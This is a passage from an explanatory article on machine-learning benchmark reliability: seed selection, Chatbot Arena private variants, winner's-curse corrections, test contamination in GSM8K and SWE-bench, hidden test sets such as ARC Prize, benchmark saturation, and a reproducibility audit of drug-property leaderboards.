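The organisers of ImageNet and GLUE withheld the test labels so that nobody could tune on them, but this led researchers to both choose models and report results on the validation set. It is hard to get test scores for twenty versions of a model when the server limits submissions, but a researcher can score all twenty on the validation set in one afternoon. Papers printed these validation scores, and later papers tried to beat them. The validation set became the test set in practice, which left no separate labelled data for choosing between models.

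A team that creates a new validation set from part of the training data has fewer examples to train on, and its score, without a selection gain, is compared with published scores that include one. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that, because large models take so much computation, developers assume it is reasonable to compare test-tuned models with each other. Their experiment with 36,000 models partly supports that assumption, since rankings barely changed when they tuned every model on the test set. Selection in that experiment was not just a search for lucky seeds, because the seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the variation in score across settings, and the learning rate for 24% to 32%.

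### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) measured how much a search for lucky seeds can raise scores. Picard trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 seconds with each of 10,000 seeds, and for twice as long with each of another 500. ImageNet models take much longer to train, so Picard took three pretrained networks, replaced the final layer of each and continued training with 50 seeds per network. Two of the three had been pretrained on unlabelled images. The last column below applies the best-of-k formula to Picard's standard deviations.

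| Experiment | Seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best seed's lead over the mean | Lead predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, long training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained with labels | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
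| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The best and worst of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 seeds were 1.82 points apart, a difference that Picard says the computer-vision community widely considers significant. The formula predicts the best seed's lead quite well, so luck across that many runs is enough to explain it.

Picard worries that the computer-vision field collectively tries 10,000 seeds, though hardly any team would do so on purpose. Major conferences in the field receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers prefer high scores. Suppose 100 teams each make a change that has no effect, train once with a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.25 points, and write a paper only if they beat the baseline's average by 0.5 points. About two teams will succeed, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Neither team chose among several runs,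 but a reader who sees only their two papers gets the same inflated result as if one team had done all 100 runs and hidden 98.

The study has limits, most of which Picard acknowledges. The CIFAR-10 network was well below the best accuracy of its time, and stronger models may vary less. Some variation remains at higher accuracy, though, since 50 runs of one entry in a training-speed benchmark scored between 93.7% and 94.5%. The ImageNet experiments probably understate the effect of the seed, because all runs of a given model started from the same pretrained parameters.

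Picard's experiment also cannot show that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, as he infers, because every run was scored on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If two equally good runs differ in correctness on about 11% of those images, the random choice of images is enough to produce the whole standard deviation of 0.23. Testing the best and worst seeds on fresh images would show how much of their difference is real.

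### What a single seed can hide

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. One risky use is fixing a single seed so that others can replicate the result. This leaves readers unable to tell whether the seed was lucky, but it involves no selection, so the count doesn't mean that half the papers reported their luckiest run. Another is varying only the seed to produce a range of scores for comparing methods. Bethard recommends choosing a seed the way one chooses a learning rate. Bias arises when developers report the same score they used to choose the seed.

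Relying on a single seed can reverse a result as well as exaggerate it. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied language models that train on their own answers, and measured how many problems each model lost the ability to solve for each one it gained. For one training method, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so the choice of seed determined whether the method seemed to add more abilities than it destroyed.

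The same study shows how selection can make a model appear to improve without further training. A common rule counts a problem as newly solved if a model failed all of its first 128 attempts and succeeded at least once in a later 128. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to a model that they had not trained between the two sets of attempts. Of the 25 mathematics problems that the model had failed in the first set, 7 counted as newly solved, each with exactly one correct answer in the second set. The rule selects problems that the model may have failed by chance, then gives it 128 more attempts at them.

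### When the selection rule is part of the method

In most benchmarks, a team can avoid selection bias by choosing its model on a validation set drawn from the same population as the test set. Domain generalisation rules this out because the test is meant to use a kind of data kept out of development. For example, a model might train on photographs, cartoons and sketches of animals, and then have to recognise animals in paintings. Developers who choose its settings on paintings have made the test no longer one of an unseen kind of image, while those who use photographs may pick a model that is good at photographs but poor at paintings.

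Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that an algorithm for this problem is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. They compared three selection rules:

1. Choose the model that does best on held-out examples from the training domains.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the domains left out.
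3. Choose the model that does best on validation examples from the test domain.

The third rule uses information that a real user would not have, so the researchers treated it as an oracle. They still allowed only one evaluation on the test domain for each combination of settings, at the end of training, so no one could pick a checkpoint that happened to score well there.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets. Ordinary training on all the domains pooled together, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the best specialised methods. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and selection rules, so their reported gains were not evidence that the specialised algorithms were better. Re-examinations of weak baselines found similar results, but here an improvement can also come from a selection rule that uses data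 from the test domain.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by human votes. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Because there is no fixed test set, the evidence about leakage across a split and repeated use of the same test examples does not apply. Only the selection effect still applies, because a score based on a limited number of votes is noisy, so the best of several scores will usually be too high.

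Arena scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. The chance that model A beats model B is

1/(1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

where s_A and s_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that companies could test several unreleased models under false names and publish only the score they preferred. In a sample from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

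The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. These cannot both describe the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger gain. The best-of-k formula implies a standard deviation between variants of about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

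Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of luck alone. For a model that wins about half its votes, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good models should gain about 14 points. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good models would gain about 22 points. A gain of 100 points would require variants that differ in quality.

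Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. They did, and a gap of 17 points, about 1.1 standard errors, is ordinary for identical models. But the researchers wanted to show that a company that may discard the lower score can move up several places by chance. One pair of copies is too few to estimate the average gain. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that difference was probably real.

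Arena also argued that if private testing reveals a variant that voters really prefer, the company releases a better model and the higher score is correct. It added that the part of the gain that comes from luck fades as visitors cast new votes on the published model. For example, if a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes will halve the error. A fixed test set has no such correction, because retesting the same model on the same images gives the same score.

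Neither point settles whether the competition was fair. A company that tests 27 variants can find the one voters like best, while a rival with a stronger set of models may submit an average one from its set. Arena replied that every provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and Arena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants. A version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* that includes this statement also says that providers receive the results for unreleased models privately.

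Private testing also benefits providers by letting them collect visitors' prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% with three variants instead of one. In another experiment, a model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without Arena data. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not measure the effect on human votes.

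The Llama 4 model Meta entered on the leaderboard differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. They added the public version and promised to change their rules.

After the dispute, Arena planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires a provider that wants a score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. The provider must also release the model within two weeks of the score, or Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. These rules deal with substituted models and temporary luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including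 that Arena permanently publish every private score and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three.

### Correcting the winner's curse

Statisticians use the term "winner's curse" when a selected winner performs worse than its winning score suggested. It affects language models even without retraining, because developers can search for a better prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two equally good systems on the same 500 questions. They reported the best score from three versions of one system and from up to 50 versions of the other.

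| Versions tried by the larger search | Its score was too high by | It beat the system with three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48.3% of the time |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76.4% of the time |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94.0% of the time |

The formula for independent scores predicts a gain of 4.9 points from 50 versions. The simulated gain was smaller, at least partly because all the versions answered the same questions, so their scores were correlated. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for choosing the highest score. In a related simulation with 50 equally good versions, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score included the true value only 49.3% of the time.

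Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions:

1. Divide the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat for ten random divisions and average the results.

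SIREN then calculates a confidence interval by randomly varying how much each question counts, including how much it affects the weights. The interval therefore accounts for uncertainty in the selection as well as in the final scores, without rerunning the search.

SIREN therefore estimates the average accuracy on new questions of a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, with better prompts more likely to be drawn, rather than the accuracy of the single best prompt. The difference is large because the prompts in the main experiments have nearly equal probabilities of being drawn. Each probability is proportional to exp(s), where s is the prompt's accuracy as a fraction, so in a shortlist of two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30%, the probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%.

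The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. They combined the two subjects with eleven language models, two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 cases. In each case they asked whether tuning the prompt had improved on the default. SIREN got the direction of the change right in 167 cases and the best prompt's score got it right in 109, judged against the expected result of SIREN's own selection rule. The two methods therefore disagreed in at least 58 cases, a third of the total.

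Most of these reversals do not seem to correct for luck. For example, the model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with the default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt. SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning made the model worse. But when Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, the average over ten random splits was 21.1%. Someone who deployed the best prompt would probably have gained from tuning. SIREN's estimate is lower mainly because it averages in weaker prompts.

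In the same comparison, scoring the winner on held-out questions lowered its score by an average of 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the subject and search method. This is a rough estimate of the winner's curse in these experiments, and it may be too high because choosing on half the questions makes it harder to identify the best prompt.

In a later analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each reporting method with its own target instead of SIREN's. The best prompt's score and SIREN each got the direction right in 165 of the 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively. This check somewhat favors the best prompt's score because it treated the observed questions as the whole population, so it did not account for luck in which questions were in the pool.

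## What does hiding the test set solve, and what does it leave?

Developers train language models on text collected from the web, which also contains public benchmarks. If the training text includes a benchmark's test items, or close paraphrases of them, the fixed split no longer separates training from testing, even if the developers never looked at the test set. This is called contamination. Hiding the test set is the obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on how much contamination raises scores, which is hard to measure because few companies publish their training data.

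### New questions for an old benchmark

One way to measure the effect is to write new questions as hard as the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. Human annotators, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every quality check. The researchers dropped another 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, and the remaining 1,205 form GSM1k.

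Harder problems could have explained the lower scores, so the researchers ran three checks. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

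The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about as well on both sets. For a model that gets 80% right, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±3 points, so chance cannot explain a drop of 8 points but could easily explain a drop of one or two. The affected models had not merely memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

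Contamination explains only part of these gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Llemma showed almost no gap, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data. A Mistral model adapted for mathematics had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems or chose checkpoints by their GSM8K scores, which would also widen the gap.

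### Why rewording is not enough

Writing new problems takes a lot of work, so many auditors reword the old ones and look for a drop in accuracy. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much contamination such an audit can detect. They trained four models on the exact wording of 100 benchmark problems, repeating the training with four seeds. Compared with problems left out of training, accuracy rose 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen.

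An auditor who compared the two versions would therefore find an advantage of only about 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that the audit misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. (A figure above 100% would mean that accuracy rose more on the rewordings than on the originals.) They had also audited five open models on GSM8K and a set of science questions, and found no advantage for the public wording. Because such an audit can miss so much, this is weak evidence that the models had not seen the questions. Similarly, when organisers refresh a benchmark by rephrasing it, a model that has learned the original questions may keep most of its advantage.

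### SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes hidden tests. However, the projects, the original fixes and the release notes are all public, so they may be in the model's training data.

OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, faulty tasks and contamination.

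Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description had left out. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

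OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one fix when given only the task's identifier. These answers are good evidence that the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had seen or how much seeing them raised the model's score.

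Faulty tests also help contaminated models more, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that would reject another correct fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly identified the software release that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, although some of the solutions may have been good guesses rather than recall.

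Hiding the tasks would have prevented much of the contamination but would not have repaired the tests. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review, checked by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public part, and a team of engineers found 249. The top model scored 80.3%, failing 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some of those tests were too lenient. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a missing requirement.

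### Agents that can look up the answers

An AI agent with web access can also find answers during the test. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish three ways an agent could get hold of them:

- from its training data;
- by searching for them during the test;
- from the evaluation software, if it puts answers or other hidden information into the prompt.

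Yang and colleagues examined nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They counted a possible leak route as closed only if they had complete evidence that no answers could get through it. None of the 27 routes met that standard, but this shows only that leaks were possible. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the evaluation software. In a separate check, they ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 to part of it.

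The study then tested whether models could recall more about SWE-bench Verified than about similar material. Earlier researchers had reported that models were much better at naming the files a fix had changed when the bug came from this benchmark, but their comparison tasks came from other projects. Yang and colleagues paired 199 benchmark tasks with public bug fixes from outside the benchmark that came from the same projects and were similar in date, length and complexity. They gave each model only the project's name and the bug description, and let it name up to three files. They removed every pair in which either description gave the answer away, and one pair in which both tasks concerned the same bug, which left 100 pairs.

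GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched controls, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64% and 57%. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's gap runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. The true gap would have to be about 19 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The controls were also public, so if the models had seen them in training, the gap would understate the contamination. In a second test, the models had to reproduce the fix, but the scoring program was too unreliable to support a conclusion.

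### Ways of hiding a test

The simplest way to hide a test set is to publish the inputs and withhold the labels, as ImageNet and Kaggle do. This offers little protection for many language benchmarks, because anyone can solve a problem such as an arithmetic question and post the answer online.

Organisers can withhold the inputs as well, but then entrants must hand over their programs. ARC Prize does this in its contests on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes how the organisers run each program on 240 hidden puzzles, with four graphics processors, no internet access and a limit of 12 hours. The program cannot send the puzzles to anyone, but the hardware and time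 limit restrict how much computation it can do. Within those limits, a model with 27 billion parameters can generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two. Companies also cannot enter models whose parameters they keep secret.

If the whole test is hidden, developers have nothing to practise on, so organisers often release a public set of the same kind. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,670 questions on Thai law. Its leaderboard uses 500 held-out questions, 29 or 30 from each of 17 areas of law, and the organisers released a validation set with the same make-up. As on Kaggle, a much higher score on the public questions than on the hidden ones suggests overfitting. But the reference answers come from court decisions, which may be in a model's training data even if the benchmark is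 not.

Organisers can also hold back some problems to check for leaks, as Zhang and colleagues did with a few finished GSM1k problems. If the main set leaked, models would be expected to do better on it than on the problems held back.

Another approach is to replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench does. A question written after a model's training ended cannot have been in that model's training data, even if the question is public. But scores from different rounds are not directly comparable unless the organisers retest the older models.

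In a prospective challenge, entrants make their predictions before anyone has published the answers. CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes, has run every two years since 1994. It uses proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out or have not yet released. OpenADMET runs similar blind challenges with unpublished measurements of how potential drugs behave in the body. Prospective challenges give the strongest protection against contamination, because the answers are not on the web for a model to learn. But they suit only fields that keep producing new results, and a method invented after the answers come out can't be tested this way until the next round.

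### ARC Prize's private puzzles

ARC Prize has combined several of these methods and still found it hard to keep a hidden test informative. Its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. The boosting attack, which combines random guesses, would not work here, because a random grid is almost never right. But a developer who adds a new technique and sees the score rise learns that some hidden puzzles call for it. Chollet and colleagues considered the accumulated risk from such leaks substantial, though they did not measure how far the leaks had raised scores.

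Comparing public and private scores could not settle the question, because the two sets were not equally hard. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the public puzzles seemed easier and listed four possible reasons: small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public puzzles, and a real difference in difficulty.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested puzzles on about 400 people and sorted the puzzles into three sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows how ARC Prize describes each set.

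| Set | Puzzles | Who can see the puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests | Live contest leaderboard and ranking of commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted people and organisations | Final contest ranking |

ARC Prize also changed its scoring in 2025 so that the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private puzzles, and the organisers reported private scores only once, at the end. Teams had to publish their programs before receiving their private scores.

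These changes protect the final ranking, but entries are now scored repeatedly on the semi-private puzzles, as they used to be on the private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest alone, about one and a half times the estimated number of scores from the four earlier competitions.

To detect overfitting, ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Its testing policy is to accept an outside entry's score on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two agree within 3 points. Sets of 120 puzzles are too small for such a strict limit. If a program solves 75% of such puzzles, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is about 5.6 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3 points about 60% of the time.

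*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a program that scored 76.1% on the public puzzles, which its developers had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The paper treats the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. By the same calculation, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +14 points, so the result is consistent with either no overfitting or a good deal of it.

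A small gap may mean that the program did not overfit to the public puzzles, or that its developers had information about both sets. Under its policy, ARC Prize treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked.

### Learning the hidden questions without seeing them

Even if nobody has leaked the hidden questions, a model can be well prepared for them if they closely resemble public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues argue that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' report on their next benchmark, explains how this could happen. A company has a model invent puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the training data may cover nearly every kind of puzzle in the hidden set.

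In one passage of its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, although the organisers had given it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, but not that the hidden puzzles leaked, because the public ones use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues could not determine how much this knowledge raised scores, or whether anyone had deliberately trained the model on such puzzles.

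Whether the score is misleading depends on what it is used to claim. A model that has practised on millions of puzzles like those in the test can solve new ones of the same kind, so its score may be a fair estimate of its accuracy on them. But the score is a poor measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, which is what ARC Prize wants to measure.

The organisers concluded that hidden sets should differ from anything public. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and each game has to be unlike the others. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports near-perfect results for coding agents on the 25 public games. It warns that these results do not show how well the agents would do on the hidden games, partly because two of the models came out after the public games and may have been trained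 on material about those games.

If the hidden set is made different from the public one, the gap between public and hidden scores no longer measures overfitting alone. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games than on the public ones, and it accepts gaps of up to 15 points, which would let a lot of overfitting go undetected.

### Who sees the questions, and who can check them

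Many leading models run only on computers their developers control, so organisers have to send those companies the questions to test them. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and it turns off web search during tests because a search could carry puzzles onto the web. It still acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time, and outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its promise. Releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues also had to send GSM1k to the companies whose models they tested, and relied on their belief that companies do not usually train on such requests.

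Hiding a test set also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. SWE-bench Pro's tasks are public, so people outside OpenAI could audit them too. One auditor reports in the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The auditor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, but anyone who doubts the finding can read the tasks. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, outsiders would have known only that scores were levelling off at about 80%, and might have blamed the models.

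Organisers can do some of this checking themselves. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two people solved each puzzle in the three evaluation sets, including the hidden ones. But answers can also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the legal citations in part of their earlier benchmark no longer matched the law after two years. Outsiders cannot spot outdated answers in a hidden test. One compromise is for organisers to publish the questions when they retire a benchmark, so that others can re-examine the old results. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025.

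The people who write and run a hidden test can always see it, and they may have an interest in the results. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, including some whose models it ranks. Its policy bars sponsors from seeing hidden puzzles or influencing what it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. An academic panel reviews the methods, though not each result. The conflict of interest is greater when a company writes the tests for its own models. OpenAI plans to invest in privately written benchmarks, which should reduce contamination from the web, but outsiders would still have to trust that the company had not used the questions, or its knowledge of them, to improve its models.

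### Do hidden benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together, usually near the top of the scale, to show which model is better. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 56 public ones and the four private ones. They advise organisers not to rely on secrecy alone.

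Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores. S is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the standard error. The study counted a benchmark as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

The standard error in this formula is much larger than usual because Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 questions and gives S = 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the actual number of questions, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and S is almost zero. When the researchers used the actual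 question counts, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

In the paper's abstract, the researchers attribute slower saturation to expert curation rather than secrecy. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age, but the groups' ages still differed somewhat, and the researchers caution that this could account for some of the gap. When they analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The second effect is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower S.

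The study did not measure memorisation, so its results do not show that hiding a test fails to prevent it. Models' scores can converge because the models have all memorised the answers, they have all learned the skill, or the test is too small to separate them. If several models master a task, even a perfectly secret test of it will saturate. Contamination can also make a benchmark look less saturated. If only one model has seen the answers, its score pulls ahead of the rest and S falls.

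Four private benchmarks are also too few to support a firm conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%. Organisers may be more likely to hide tests that attract heavy competition, and those might saturate quickly whether or not they are hidden. To find out what secrecy prevents, researchers need to test the same models on public and hidden questions of equal difficulty, as GSM1k did, with enough questions to detect a gap of a few points.

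## Can leaderboard results be reproduced, and what must be reported?

Many public leaderboards list scores that the entrants calculated themselves. Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), a drug-research platform, publishes the test labels for its 22 drug-property leaderboards, and entrants run the evaluation on their own computers. Outsiders can check such a score only by rerunning the model.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tried to do this for the top three entries on all 22 leaderboards. The same models kept reappearing, so the list came to ten. Each model went through up to four checks, and one that failed a check went no further:

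1. Install the model from its public code and instructions, and reproduce its score on the leaderboard where it ranks highest.
2. Look for test molecules, or close relatives of them, in the training data.
3. Read the paper and code to confirm that the developers did not tune on the test set.
4. Rerun the model on its leaderboards and recalculate its ranks.

| Model | Best rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
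| CFA | First | Links to the code were dead |
| ADMETrix | First | Installation failed |
| SimGCN | Third | Installation failed |
| ZairaChem | First | Installed, but crashed when run |
| MiniMol | First | Pretraining data included forms of test molecules |
| GradientBoost | First | Tuning used test molecules |
| XGBoost | Second | Tuning used test molecules |
| CaliciBoost | First | Passed |
| MapLight | First | Passed |
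| MapLight + GNN | First | Passed |

### Why seven models failed

Four models failed before the auditors could test them. CFA held first place on two leaderboards, but the links to its code on TDC's website and in its paper no longer worked. ADMETrix and SimGCN failed because the auditors could not rebuild their environments, the specific package versions each program needs. ADMETrix's instructions allowed many versions of Python, but its packages required a narrow range, and some of their requirements conflicted. SimGCN's instructions did not specify compatible versions of its two main libraries. ZairaChem's installation script also lacked this information, so the program installed but then crashed.

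These four failures do not show that the scores were wrong. The auditors acted as ordinary users and did not ask the developers for help, though they agree that asking would probably have solved many of the problems. But if nobody else can obtain a score, readers have no way to find an error in it.

MiniMol, which was first on seven leaderboards, failed the second check. This neural network trained on about six million molecules before its developers adapted it to TDC's tasks. The developers tried to remove TDC's test molecules from this training data by comparing SMILES strings, which describe a molecule's structure as text. However, stereoisomers (molecules with the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space) have different strings, and some strings omit the arrangement. The filter missed the drug danazol because its string specifies the arrangement in a TDC test set but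 not in MiniMol's training data.

Koleiev and colleagues did not measure how much this raised MiniMol's scores. The six million molecules came with labels from gene-activity, biochemical and quantum-chemical datasets, so a test molecule could appear among them without revealing its TDC label.

GradientBoost and XGBoost, both by one developer, failed because of a single function call. Before choosing hyperparameters, each program randomly split the whole dataset again, including the official test set, so some test molecules ended up in the validation set used for tuning. When the auditors corrected the call, GradientBoost fell from first to third on the leaderboard for binding to blood proteins, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth on the one for passage through gut cells. Both programs had passed the first check because the same leak occurred on every run, which made their inflated scores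 reproducible.

The three models that passed did not match their published results exactly. CaliciBoost's average error on gut permeability was 0.271, compared with 0.256 on the leaderboard, but it still ranked first. MapLight + GNN kept its rank on 13 of the 22 leaderboards, rose on five and fell on four. MapLight kept its rank on 11, rose on four and fell on seven. Most of their scores were within 0.01 of the published ones.

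The exception was the task on bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, where both MapLight models did much worse than their published results. The auditors suspect that TDC had changed the data. TDC does not give its datasets version numbers or publish a log of changes, so this is hard to confirm or rule out.

### Climbing the leaderboard by tuning on the test set
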